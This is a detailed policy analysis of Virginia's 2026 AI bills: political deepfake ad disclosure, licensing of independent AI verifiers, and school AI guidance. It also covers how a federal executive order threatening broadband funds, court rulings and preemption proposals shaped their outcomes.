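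The elections department would have struggled to apply these rules. It told the Virginia Department of Planning and Budget that it had averaged 169 complaints about campaign ads over the past four years, each taking one to eight hours to research. It considered the new work "routine" and asked for no money, but warned that judging AI ads could require technology it did not have and that it had few qualified staff. The department might have found it difficult to disprove a sponsor's denial that it had used AI.

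### Would the 5th District ad have needed a label?

The district committee was a sponsor under the bill, which names congressional district party committees, and it had paid for the ad. Ryer's defence would not have helped the committee, because a realistic AI-generated scene counted as synthetic media even if nobody in it spoke.

The ad probably also fell outside the bill because of its timing. In February the general election was more than eight months away, and even a June primary would have been well outside the 60-day window. The bill also covered only ads that referred to a candidate, and WHRO's written report does not describe what the ad showed. It may have been about a referendum. Raw Story reported that Virginians voted on April 21 on a constitutional amendment to let the General Assembly redraw the state's congressional districts. The 5th Congressional District of Virginia Republican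 Committee (2026) listed $3,180 for "Referendum Signs" on February 10 and $10,025 for "Social Media Posts" on February 13 in its finance report for January to March. The finance report does not link either payment to the AI ad. If the ad was about the referendum and did not refer to a candidate, SB 141 would not have required a label at any time of year.

If the committee had instead run a realistic AI video about a county board candidate in October, with the law in force, the video would have had to open with the disclaimer. Without it, the committee would have risked a penalty larger than everything it spent on social media in February, and a voter in the county could have gone to court to have the video taken down.

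The Spanberger video shows two more gaps. First, Spanberger had been governor for only a few weeks and was not a candidate. Second, the bill depended on spending, so a volunteer who made a video with a free AI tool and posted it without paying to promote it might have escaped the rule. A witness raised this second problem at a House hearing on a similar bill, according to *Panel moves bill requiring disclosure when campaigns use synthetic media* (2026), an AI-written summary on Citizen Portal. Ryer's point about cost makes this gap more important, because people have to pay for these videos less often as they become cheaper.

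### How the disclosure rule disappeared

Two House bills had the same official summary as Salim's, and neither got out of the Committee on Privileges and Elections. A subcommittee voted 7 to 1 on February 3 to table one of them, Republican Delegate Tom Garrett's HB 982, according to VPAP's *HB982* (2026). LegiScan lists HB 982 as left in committee on February 18. VPM News probably meant this bill when it reported that the House had already tabled a measure like Salim's.

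The same subcommittee supported HB 868, from Democratic Delegate Rae Cousins, by 6 votes to 2. Three days later the full committee continued it to 2027 by voice vote, according to VPAP's *HB868* (2026). Citizen Portal reports that the subcommittee had given Cousins until that Friday to refine the language, so the bill may have been delayed because of its drafting. It also reports that the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity and the Humanization Project raised constitutional objections and warned that investigators could use the law to expose small non-profits' donors. PolicyRisk's *VA HB868 2027* lists the bill as in committee for the next session.

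SB 141 had passed the Senate 34 to 4 on February 16, four days before WHRO's report, according to VPAP's *SB141* (2026). Democrats held 21 seats there, so at least 13 Republicans voted for it. The House first assigned it to the Privileges and Elections Committee, which sent it on to Hayes's technology committee on February 27.

On March 9, the last day for committee action, Hayes's committee replaced the disclosure rule. Kutner (2026), in *Virginia effort to force disclosure on AI political ads*, described the new version as a fast-track defamation law. Someone who believed a political ad was false and defamatory could sue, and courts would have to give the case priority. BillTrack50's *VA SB141* (2026) adds that the new provision covered the 30 days before an election and let candidates ask for an injunction against further distribution. Hayes told the committee the new version would frame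 the bill as protecting elections and making sure "voters aren't manipulated". The members approved it 15 to 6, along with a letter asking for a study of AI in political ads before the 2027 session.

Kutner gives no reason for the switch. Two of Hayes's three tests, cost and data privacy, are poor explanations. The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget had found that the disclosure version needed no budget amendment, and that version did not regulate companies' use of personal data. The third test is the risk to the broadband money, which the committee could have reduced by removing the only duty that concerned AI. Doubts about free speech are an equally plausible reason, and the public record does not show the actual one.

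The new version was more divisive, and the House passed it 62 to 34 on March 12. Citizen Portal's *Delegates debate and pass bill allowing injunctive relief* (2026) reports that opponents complained of missing definitions and feared that candidates would seek out friendly courts. One delegate called the proposal "Orwellian" because a candidate could ask a judge to silence a private citizen during a campaign.

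The Senate rejected the House version 40–0 the same day, and the chambers appointed a conference committee that included Salim, Hayes and Maldonado and had two days to reach an agreement. The Virginia House of Delegates' *House Minutes* (2026) for March 14 list dozens of votes on conference reports but none on SB 141. The bill failed in conference that day, according to BillTrack50, and never reached Governor Spanberger.

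The delay may have harmed voters less than it seems. SB 141 would have exempted federal candidates' own ads, and Virginia's main races in November 2026 were federal. All 140 General Assembly seats are next up for election in November 2027, so a law passed in the 2027 session could still take effect before then.

### The order and the First Amendment

A disclosure law faced a second federal risk in 2026, besides the threat to the broadband money. A court could have struck it down under the First Amendment, regardless of who was president or what happened to the money.

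The order's objection to compelled disclosure by AI developers and deployers fits SB 141 only loosely. The bill imposed no requirements on companies that build AI tools, and it is doubtful that a party committee becomes a "deployer" by making a video with one. The objection also applies only to unconstitutional disclosure requirements, so it would not have covered a lawful label, although the Commerce Department could still have listed SB 141 for conflicting with the order's general policy. Elections are not among the subjects that section 8(b) expressly leaves to the states.

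Although Maryland faced the same executive order, its governor approved a law on election misinformation and deepfakes on May 12, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026).

Free speech objections in Virginia predated the executive order. In 2025 the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) opposed two Virginia bills, SB 775 and HB 2479, that would have penalised people for sharing certain realistic deepfakes of candidates. Nancy Morgan, who coordinates a campaign finance group, wrote in the Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for 02/27/2026 Privileges and Elections* (2026) that both chambers passed a bill in 2025 but the governor vetoed it. She argued that SB 141 did not ban speech but "simply requires transparency". Raymond Fary of Rockingham County compared the label to the existing requirement that campaign ads disclose who paid for them.

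The comparison with funder disclosure is the best argument for the bill, but it is imperfect. Naming a funder does not change an ad's message, but SB 141 would have required a sponsor to open its own ad with a warning that the events in it might not have happened.

Courts have mostly ruled against comparable laws. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) gives the fullest reasoning. The order, issued on August 29, struck down California's AB 2839, which banned "materially deceptive" digital media likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. The court accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections and that deepfakes threatened them. But a law that restricts political speech because of its content must also use the least restrictive means available. The court found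 that AB 2839 did not, because defamation law already offered a remedy and the state could have relied on fact-checking or public education. It also objected that almost anyone who received the material could sue.

SB 141 was narrower than AB 2839. It did not ban labelled ads, and it applied equally to ads that flattered a candidate and ads that attacked one. It also exempted satire, which California had required to be labelled. But it would have let any registered voter who received an ad sue to stop it, and the court criticised a similar provision in AB 2839.

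A ruling from Hawaii was worse news for Salim. Hawaii's Act 191 made it a crime to recklessly distribute deceptive media about candidates, but exempted anything with a clear disclaimer. Calvert (2026) explains in *Regulating Political Deepfakes* that Judge Shanlyn Park permanently blocked the law despite this exemption, because crowd-sourced fact-checking, corrections by the state and voter education would restrict less speech. The Washington Times (2026) reported the decision on January 31, more than two weeks before the Virginia Senate voted. Virginia could still have defended its own rule by arguing that it covered only paid ads and exempted satirists.

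The most recent decision went the same way. Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* reported in September 2026 that Judge Susan Watters had ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking Montana's new election deepfake law. Minnesota's law is still in dispute. According to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*, the state's attorney general asked a judge to dismiss X Corp.'s challenge, arguing that the company faced no credible threat of prosecution. A dismissal on that ground would leave the free speech question unanswered.

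A judge struck down a separate California law that required social media companies to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report. The Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes* explains that he relied on Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. That ruling would have mattered less in Virginia because SB 141 did not cover platforms.

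None of these trial court rulings binds a court in Virginia. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state, has not been much more receptive to laws on campaign speech. In *Grimmett v. Freeman*, a 2023 ruling cited in the California decision, it invalidated a ban on "derogatory reports" about candidates. That law punished criticism, while SB 141 only required a label, so the ruling does not decide whether Virginia could have enforced SB 141.

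The House's defamation version was closer to the California court's suggestion that a state could let only candidates who were actually harmed by unprotected false speech sue. But the House version would also have asked judges to stop an ad within weeks of an election, possibly before a full trial had established that it was false. John Coleman, a lawyer at FIRE, told Kutner that courts could not realistically hear such claims in 30 days. He also thought that voters, rather than judges, should decide what was true. By removing the label, Hayes's committee made the bill a less likely target for the Commerce Department but gave opponents a new First Amendment objection.

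## The bills that passed: studies, school guidance and advisory work

By the time SB 141 failed in conference on March 14, both chambers had agreed on two other AI proposals, each weaker than the bill originally introduced. Hayes had proposed that the state license independent inspectors of AI systems, but the chambers agreed only to study the idea. Delegate Sam Rasoul, a Roanoke Democrat, wanted to stop schools from requiring students to use chatbots. The law that passed instead requires the Department of Education to collect information and write guidance.

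### HB 797 and SB 384: licensing the inspectors

The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026), as Hayes introduced it on January 13, would have created a licence for "independent verification organizations", issued by the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA), which runs computer services for the executive branch. These organizations, not the state, would have assessed whether AI systems followed best practices for preventing personal injury and property damage. Radio IQ compared the scheme to certification by the Better Business Bureau.

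Suppose a non-profit wanted to verify that chatbots do not encourage self-harm. It would have applied to VITA with a detailed plan, including:

- its definition of an acceptable level of risk
- the measurements it would use, with a target for each
- the safeguards it would expect from companies, and how it would test them
- what companies would have to disclose about incidents and later changes to their products
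- how it would order corrections and withdraw its approval
- its funding, governance and staff qualifications

VITA could have granted the licence only if the non-profit was independent of the AI industry and its plan would keep the risk acceptable. If the plan dealt well with self-harm but poorly with dangerous medical advice, the licence would have covered only self-harm. A chatbot company could then have sought verification and accepted continuing checks. If the company later stopped cooperating, the non-profit would have had to withdraw its approval. The non-profit would have sent VITA an annual report for publication, with trade secrets removed.

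A new Artificial Intelligence Safety Advisory Council of up to 12 people would have helped VITA license and audit the verifiers. Its members would not have been allowed to work for an AI company or own shares in one, and would have had to wait a year after leaving the council before joining one.

The plan had some problems. Each applicant would have proposed its own definition of acceptable risk, so two verifiers could have set different standards for the same danger, and companies could have chosen the easier one. The bill did not settle who would pay the verifiers and left the rules on funding and conflicts of interest to VITA. It also required VITA to revoke a verifier's licence if an approved product caused material harm of the kind the verifier was supposed to prevent. But a chatbot with millions of users could meet a sensible safety target and still hurt someone. VITA could have given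 the verifier a chance to fix the problem first, but only if it decided the public interest required this.

Companies had little reason to take part. The bill did not protect a verified company from lawsuits or help it win state contracts. The main benefit would have been the trust of customers, and perhaps of insurers.

### From a licence to a study

The House technology committee approved a revised licensing bill on February 2, and the Appropriations Committee rewrote it a week later. That version stated that verification was voluntary for AI developers and users. It would have let VITA choose not to issue any licences, given the attorney general a seat on the advisory council and protected the state from lawsuits over verified products. Verifiers would have had to tell VITA about major changes to their plans, and VITA would have had 180 days to reject them.

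The House passed the bill 79 to 19 on February 16. BillTrack50's *VA HB797* (2026) describes that version as a licensing framework, so the delegates in favor were voting for the licensing plan rather than a study.

The Senate had already dropped licensing from its companion bill, SB 384, sponsored by Senator Angelia Williams Graves, a Norfolk Democrat. The General Laws and Technology Committee approved the bill 13 to 1, with one abstention, on January 28, according to VPAP's *SB384* (2026). On February 4, the Finance and Appropriations Committee replaced the whole text with an instruction to JCOTS to study licensing, as the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) shows. The General Laws and Technology Committee then put the same wording into Hayes's bill through a substitute dated February 24, according to the Virginia General Assembly.

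| | Introduced, January 13 | Passed by House, February 16 | Enacted, April 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for verifiers | Required | At VITA's discretion | None; JCOTS studies the idea |
| Duty on AI companies to seek verification | None | None, stated explicitly | None |
| Advisory council | Up to 12 members | Up to 12 members and the attorney general | None |

FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026) gives the votes:

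| Date in 2026 | Body | Vote on HB 797 | What members voted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2 | House technology subcommittee | 8–2 | Licensing |
| February 2 | House technology committee | 18–4 | Licensing |
| February 9 | House Appropriations Committee | 22–0 | Licensing |
| February 16 | House | 79–19 | Licensing |
| March 9 | Senate | 40–0 | Study |
| March 10 | House | 84–14 | Study |

Eight of the 19 delegates who had opposed licensing voted for the study. Governor Spanberger signed HB 797 on April 8. SB 384, which has the same text, also became law, as the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*.

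Hayes told Radio IQ in May that he had turned his bill into a study because the president had threatened the states' broadband money. The timing partly supports his account, since the Senate substitute for HB 797 appeared the day after his committee postponed Salim's insurance bill. He could hardly have justified pursuing his own licensing plan that week to the sponsors whose bills he was holding back.

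But the executive order was already a month old when Hayes introduced HB 797, and he let the House pass the licensing version anyway. The study wording also came from a Senate committee that reviews spending, while the House was still working on licences. Cost may have mattered, especially since one of the questions for JCOTS is what a verification framework would cost the state. The order probably made Hayes more willing to accept the Senate's version, but it is unlikely to be the only reason that version existed.

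The licensing plan was also a poor match for the order's idea of an onerous law because companies were free to ignore the verifiers. A federal official could have argued that a voluntary certificate might become compulsory in practice if insurers or large customers began to demand it, but this was unlikely in February 2026.

### What JCOTS had to find out

The law, as published by the Virginia General Assembly, directs JCOTS to evaluate whether a verification framework is feasible and what effect it would have. The commission must consider:

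- the nature and size of the risks from AI used in Virginia
- whether those risks can be identified and measured
- existing standards that companies use to reduce them
- current methods of testing whether those safeguards work
- how other states assess AI against industry standards
- what a framework would cost

If JCOTS recommends a framework, it must also evaluate whether licensing verifiers is feasible and whether VITA or another agency could manage it. The law requires a report to the chairs of four legislative committees by November 1, 2026.

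There was a good case for asking these questions first. Hayes's original bill assumed that an applicant could define an acceptable level of risk and measure it, which is what the second item asks JCOTS to establish. VITA's suitability was also uncertain, because judging a plan to measure a chatbot's dangers would have been quite different from its usual work. According to a briefing included with the Joint Commission on Technology and Science's *Electronic Participation Policy* (2026), the agency has about 350 staff, who mainly handle cybersecurity, infrastructure, technology standards and purchasing for state bodies.

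According to the same papers, from the commission's May 6 meeting, JCOTS was arranging a university contract to support the research. That left the university less than six months before the deadline. The commission had scheduled its autumn meetings for October 8 and November 4, so the findings would have had to be ready by October 8 for members to discuss them at a regular meeting before the deadline.

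A study ordered by law still gave the idea more standing than most of the postponed bills had. Legislative committees sent JCOTS eight other bills by letter, and the commission chose how much work to do on each. For the FAIR AI Act, it planned only a "resource brief" listing interested parties, points to consider and recent literature.

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, called the signed bills "landmark" legislation and said Virginia was the first state to advance the framework through legislation. This overstates what the law does, because it does not create a framework or commit the General Assembly to one.

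### Delegate Griffin's objection

Delegate Timothy Griffin, a Republican, was one of the two subcommittee members who voted against HB 797, objecting to licences rather than to the study. All Virginia News' *Virginia Delegate Opposes House Bill 797 on AI Over Competitiveness Fears* (2026) reported his reasons on November 12 as though legislators were still considering the bill, which had been law for seven months. The article says he spoke at a communications subcommittee meeting and intended to vote no. Virginia House of Delegates records show that this subcommittee heard the bill on February 2 and that Griffin voted against it that morning, so he almost certainly made the remarks then.

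Griffin thought it unwise for each state to regulate AI differently. He said that in an international arms race, states with extra rules would lose talent and investment, and that a large federal package had begun to set some limits on AI. He also doubted that government could regulate AI competently. That morning he had been unable to walk from his hotel because Richmond's streets were covered in ice, which he blamed on local mismanagement.

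His first argument resembles the White House's, but it doesn't fit HB 797 well. Companies complain about conflicting state laws because they have to obey all of them, but they could have ignored Virginia's verifiers. The article does not identify the federal package, and Cardinal News reported that spring that neither chamber of Congress yet had a bill for a national AI framework. Griffin's doubt about competence was more relevant. VITA would have had to tell good safety tests from bad ones, and the state lacks that kind of expertise, as Allmann acknowledged in her chatbot study.

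### HB 1186 and SB 394: guidance for schools

Rasoul told Radio IQ that AI and technology in classrooms were "among the top immediate threats to our education system". His original HB 1186 would have required school districts to adopt policies under which no student had to use an AI chatbot for schoolwork, according to WHRO's *Spanberger to consider legislation requiring state guidance on AI in schools* (2026). Senator Pekarsky's SB 394 would instead have had the state Board of Education issue guidance on AI.

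The House removed the rule on chatbots. According to VPAP's *HB1186* (2026), the version that delegates passed by 95 to 1 on February 17 only required the Department of Education to collect information. Each school district would have described how it used AI to teach students and what policies its school board had adopted, and the department would have summarised the answers for legislators by November 1.

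On February 23, Hayes's committee sent Pekarsky's bill, SB 394, to the House education committee without taking it up, VPM News reported. The bill therefore did not have to pass Hayes's three tests in a committee vote.

The Senate rewrote HB 1186, the House unanimously rejected the changes, and the chambers appointed a conference committee that included both patrons. The committee's compromise was closer to Pekarsky's bill. On March 13, the House approved the new HB 1186 by 95 to 0 and the Senate approved it by 38 to 1. SB 394 passed the House by 95 to 0 and the Senate by 37 to 2. WHRO reports that Senator Danica Roem, a Democrat from Prince William, was the only senator to oppose both. Williams Mullen lists both bills as signed into law.

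The compromise has three parts, as WHRO describes it:

- **Guidance.** The Department of Education must publish guidelines online for "the safe, ethical, and equitable use" of AI in schools. They must cover student data privacy, teacher training and protection against biased AI, among other subjects.
- **Data collection.** The department must work with local school districts to compile details of the AI systems they already use for teaching.
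- **A pilot programme.** Until July 1, 2030, the state will help school districts try new AI applications, tutoring and support for teachers. Proposals that serve diverse student populations, including high-poverty, rural and under-resourced districts, get priority.

Rasoul began with a bill to protect students from having to use AI, but ended with a pilot programme that helps schools adopt more of it. He first told VPM News that the law offered a way to guard against risks to students, and later told Radio IQ that it fell far short of the mandate he wanted.

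Governor Youngkin had already issued an executive order directing the department to produce resources on AI for schools, and the department said it would amend its existing guidance once the bills became law. The bills are harder to undo than the order because only the General Assembly can repeal a statute, whereas a governor can withdraw an executive order alone.

Natasha Heny, an associate professor of education at the University of Virginia, told VPM News that teachers wanted reassurance as well as guidance. Technology companies offer them products that can seem like "miracle workers", and most teachers cannot properly evaluate the companies' claims. She hoped the guidelines would give school systems access to experts who could. Guidelines can list questions for a school board to ask a company, but the state would still have to find and pay those experts.

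The law also does only part of what Pekarsky wanted for students' data. Privacy guidance can encourage schools to use contracts that restrict companies from selling the data, but it does not ban those sales.

### Did the order narrow the school bills?

"Our goal with this bill is not to encroach on the EO," Rasoul told Radio IQ. Pekarsky said she and the other legislators had worked with Spanberger's administration to make sure there was "no worry" about a conflict. These statements show that the negotiators checked the compromise against the executive order, but not that the order was the reason Rasoul's original rule was dropped.

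His rule would have applied to school districts, not AI companies. It might have reduced demand for classroom chatbots, but a federal official would have struggled to describe a school's homework policy as a burden on AI developers. Legislators may also have dropped it because they disagreed with it. Pekarsky, whose approach prevailed, believed that AI was already in classrooms and that schools needed help managing it.

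WHRO attributes her optimism to the order's child-safety exemption, but that exemption applies only to the proposal to Congress. The bill's contents protected it better, because the administration had little reason to oppose a bill that instructs a state agency and offers schools help with buying AI.

### HJ 32, HB 580 and the missing advisory board

Cardinal News reported three more AI measures as having passed unanimously, and gave a number for only one of them.

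HJ 32 directs JLARC, the legislature's audit body, to study the AI policies of Virginia's colleges and universities. Delegate Amy Laufer, a Charlottesville Democrat, introduced the measure. According to VPAP's *HJ32* (2026), the House agreed to it 97 to 0 on February 11, and the Senate did so on March 3. Because it is a resolution, it did not need the governor's signature.

JLARC must examine how each policy deals with academic integrity, data privacy, access, transparency and the freedom of teaching staff to set their own rules. It must then draft a model policy and recommend teaching materials and tools for a statewide clearinghouse. Laufer's reason was that "students are going to have to use these tools in the workforce," as quoted in All Virginia News' *JLARC Ordered to Study AI Policies Across Virginia’s Colleges and Universities* (2026). Andy Pennock, who co-chaired a University of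 Virginia task force on AI, worried more about inequality, because leading universities can afford advanced AI tools that community colleges cannot.

The House moved the deadline back a year, and the final text of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Joint Resolution No. 32* (2026) gives JLARC until November 30, 2027. Colleges will have the model policy in time for the 2028 session at the earliest, and they are not required to adopt it. The resolution is separate from a broader study of AI in Virginia that JLARC's *2026 Workplan* (2026) scheduled for October 2026.

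The consumer protection measure appears to be HB 580, from Delegate Jackie Glass, who also chaired the subcommittee that heard HB 797. Legilist's *Artificial Intelligence Bills* (2026) lists HB 580 as enacted, with a title about how the Division of Consumer Counsel, part of the attorney general's office, receives and investigates complaints. Cardinal News reports that the bill adds programmes on AI fraud and abuse to the division's duties.

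Virginia did not create the remaining item, an AI safety advisory board under VITA. The description matches the council in the early versions of HB 797 and SB 384, which the Senate removed when it turned the bills into studies. The mistake is easy to make because Legilist's *HB 797* (2026) shows the bill's original summary, which includes the advisory board, next to the status "enacted".

### How many AI bills passed

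Published accounts disagree on how many AI bills passed during the session. Radio IQ reported in May that one AI-related law, Rasoul's, had passed. Williams Mullen listed two pairs of AI bills as signed, and Cardinal News wrote of "a few". Allmann, of JCOTS, thought all of them had probably failed.

The General Assembly passed four measures with an express purpose related to AI, counting companion bills once. Three are laws and one is a resolution.

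| Measure | Form | Public body responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| HB 797 / SB 384 | Law | JCOTS | Study independent verification of AI |
| HB 1186 / SB 394 | Law | Department of Education | Guidance, data collection and a pilot programme |
| HB 580 | Law | Division of Consumer Counsel | Programmes on AI fraud and abuse |
| HJ 32 | Resolution | JLARC | Study college AI policies and draft a model |

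A looser definition of an AI law gives a higher count. Legilist puts 29 measures in its AI category, and the 25 on its first page include two more that became law, SB 245 on schools' use of social media and HB 171 on internet safety lessons. Radio IQ's lower count makes sense if a study does not qualify as an AI law and HB 580 is mainly about consumer complaints. Allmann's remark is closest to the truth if the question is whether Virginia passed any of the rules legislators had proposed for AI companies.

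The duties in all four measures fall on public bodies, according to the available texts and news reports. None of the measures sets rules for how developers build, test or label products, though companies may feel some effect if the attorney general's office pursues more AI fraud or schools become more careful buyers.

That helped the measures survive, but it was not enough. HB 310 on state jobs and Clark's two police bills also dealt mainly with public bodies, yet all three failed. Hayes's licensing plan was voluntary for AI companies, and it still became a study. The successful measures also required less of public bodies. A department can write guidance without publishing an inventory of its software or explaining to staff why a job was eliminated.

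Outside the AI category, legislators were less timid: the downcoding law does bind private insurers.

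## What Washington and Richmond did after the session

The Commerce Department missed its March 11 deadline to issue a notice tying leftover BEAD money to state AI laws. It had still not issued the notice by September 29, when Roll Call published *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026). By then Governor Spanberger had created an AI task force and was arguing that states had to act because the federal government would not.

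### The notice that did not come

In March the states were waiting for ordinary guidance on how they could spend their non-deployment funds and for the section 5(a) notice on AI laws. Days before the deadline, NTIA said it was "taking additional time" to review comments from listening sessions on possible uses of the money. That explained the delay in the guidance but not in the AI notice, which did not appear either.

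Officials then set new dates for the guidance and missed those too.

| Date in 2026 | Statement or action |
|---|---|
| April | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tells senators he expects a plan within two months |
| June 30 | NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, tells a House subcommittee the guidance will come "this summer" |
| September 3 | NTIA opens a new round of construction funding and leaves other uses to "subsequent guidance" |
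| September 4 | NTIA says further guidance is not coming right away |

At the June hearing Roth also said there was "no final decision" on the AI notice, according to Roll Call. She would not say whether states that regulate AI would lose money.

It is less clear whether the Commerce Department finished its list of onerous laws. Roll Call discussed the overdue notice in June and September but did not say whether the list was done. In July, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which Colorado had already repealed.

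As of late September, no state had lost its leftover money under section 5(a), because the department had issued no notice under which to refuse it. But the states could not spend the money either. The delay held up as much as $21 billion and affected states whether or not they regulated AI. Virginia, which had postponed its chatbot and insurance bills, was waiting for the same guidance as the 16 states that, by JCOTS's count, had passed chatbot laws.

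Hayes's committee could not have known this in February, when the notice was due within weeks. NTIA has not withdrawn the threat, and a notice could still apply to laws that states passed in the meantime.

### What Virginia can do with its share

Virginia's housing department had hoped to spend the state's remaining $936 million or so on mobile coverage, broadband in apartments, help for people getting online, and homes the federal maps had missed.

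The September round may pay for the last of these. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reported that the round would cover "newly identified unserved locations", including places that became eligible because federal maps had changed or a provider had defaulted under another programme. NTIA did not say how much of the leftover money it would use. *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026) reported that state broadband officials were glad to reach more homes but had mixed feelings about the policy.

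The law that created BEAD expressly allows spending on apartment buildings and on programmes that help people use broadband, so two more of Virginia's ideas have a clear legal basis but no federal guidance. Mobile coverage is not among the specific uses Roll Call lists, so Virginia might have to rely on a clause that lets NTIA approve other uses it considers necessary to the programme's goals.

Virginia also has competition for NTIA's attention. After the listening sessions, the agency highlighted newer emergency-call systems, faster permitting, screen time in classrooms and more resilient networks. Senator Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, wants to spend some of the money on precision agriculture. Some legislators had worried that the Commerce Department would return the money to the Treasury, but in February Lutnick committed to spending it as the statute directs.

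Neenan (2026) reported in *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations* that by November 12 the states had received lists of locations tentatively eligible for the new round. They had about three months, into February 2027, to hear and decide challenges to the lists. The General Assembly will be in session again then, so Virginia's legislators may have to vote on AI bills before they know how much leftover money the state could still lose.

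### Whether NTIA may withhold the money

The phrase "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law" in Section 5(a) limits the threat, because a president cannot add a condition to BEAD that Congress did not authorise. NTIA would have to find its authority in the statute.

Roth hinted at the administration's case in June, when she told Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, that broadband and AI have a "symbiotic relationship". This is close to the theory McGrail had attributed to the administration. Roth did not explain how the relationship would give her agency power over state AI laws. She promised only that the result of the agency's review would "comply with the law".

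According to Roll Call, Matsui answered that Congress had passed the infrastructure law to get people connected and had not made the money depend on a state's AI policy.

NTIA could cite the clause on additional uses in reply. The clause covers "any use determined necessary" by the agency "to facilitate the goals of the program", and NTIA could argue that a state's AI laws work against those goals. But the clause concerns what the money can buy. It might let NTIA approve an upgrade to Virginia's emergency-call system. The statute already permits spending on apartment wiring, so NTIA would be making a much larger claim if it used the clause to refuse Virginia that money because the state regulates chatbots.

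The delay has made this argument difficult to test, because a state would struggle to challenge a condition that NTIA has not adopted. Meanwhile, legislators have to consider the threat without a court ruling on it.

In September, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia and five other senators sent a letter asking NTIA to release the guidance. Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat who says she helped negotiate the programme's broadband provisions, led the letter, and Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy signed it. The senators argued that states could use the money for workforce training, telehealth and technical help for rural businesses while the new construction round went ahead. Roll Call quotes nothing from the letter about the dispute over AI laws. If the letter left it out, that may have made it easier for Republicans to sign.

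### California's broadband conditions

NTIA did use BEAD money to pressure a state over its laws in 2026, but those laws concerned internet service. Dayen (2026) reported in October, in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*, that Governor Gavin Newsom had until November 1 to accept a $1.42 billion grant. Accepting it would prevent California from enforcing state internet regulations for 14 years.

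Advocacy groups urged California to refuse, but the state took the money. It also made clear that it hoped to go on enforcing two sets of rules, on net neutrality and on carriers of last resort (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). Net neutrality rules stop internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest, and carrier of last resort rules oblige certain phone companies to serve anyone in their territory who asks. Two days later, Neenan reported that NTIA was not persuaded (2026, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*).

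California is a poor test of the threat to withhold broadband money over state AI laws. Its grant was for building networks, while section 5(a) of the order covers only the money left over afterwards. McGrail's main objection, that AI laws have nothing to do with the broadband programme, would not help California much, because net neutrality is plainly connected to broadband.

The method still matters to Virginia because California faced a choice over its internet rules much like the one section 5(b) of the executive order could create for states with AI laws. NTIA could try to add a similar AI condition to a later award. A state that had already passed an AI law would then have to choose, as California did, between enforcing it and taking the money, and could not be sure that accepting the money under protest would protect it.

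California's experience is also somewhat reassuring. The state regulates both frontier AI developers and chatbots, and NTIA had approved its construction plan by the end of August, though California had waited longer than most states. At the June hearing, Representative Nanette Barragán, a California Democrat, doubted it was a coincidence that the only two states without approval, California and Illinois, were among the most Democratic. Roth denied that anyone had told her to slow California's application or that she was holding it to a different standard.

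### The Justice Department and Minnesota

The executive order also threatened states with lawsuits. In August the Justice Department supported xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in its challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudify" technology, which uses AI to create fake nude images of people. Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that a federal judge was considering whether to block the law.

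The Justice Department filed a statement of interest, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Such a filing lets the federal government give its view in a case that someone else has brought. It shows that the department was willing to side with a company against a state AI law in court, but not that the AI Litigation Task Force has itself sued a state.

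Pfefferkorn had predicted that federal officials would avoid challenging state child-safety laws because it would look terrible. The filing does not prove her wrong, since Minnesota's ban on fake nude images is not only about children. But few state AI laws are easier to sympathize with, and the department opposed the state anyway. Virginia legislators who hope that a bill's purpose will protect it now have less reason for confidence than they had in January.

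The Justice Department joining an existing lawsuit may be a more realistic danger for a state than its task force filing one. A technology company that objected to a Virginia chatbot law could sue first and ask the department for support. If the department joined, Virginia would have to defend the law against both, whatever happened to its broadband money.

In November the Justice Department created another AI task force, this one focused on the misuse of AI. Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, reported that it coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and is the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force. It is separate from the executive order's AI Litigation Task Force, which exists to challenge state laws.

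### Preemption in Congress

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed that Congress preempt state AI laws for three years. Their draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft was one of a growing number of federal proposals, and that a safety group thought it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

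GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the preempted laws as those "related to AI development". If the final wording kept that limit, the effect on Virginia's 2026 bills would vary:

- The FAIR AI Act would be the most exposed, because it required developers of base models to disclose facts about them.
- Salim's insurance and political advertising bills would probably survive, since they regulated insurers and advertisers who use AI.
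- SB 796 is harder to place. It applied to companies that operate chatbots, but many of them also develop the underlying models, and a duty to detect suicidal users affects how a company designs its product.

A three-year limit on preemption would also give Virginia's legislature, which meets every winter, a date to plan around. It could study a subject and draft a bill while the federal law was in force, then pass the bill when the preemption ended, though Congress could just as easily extend the deadline.

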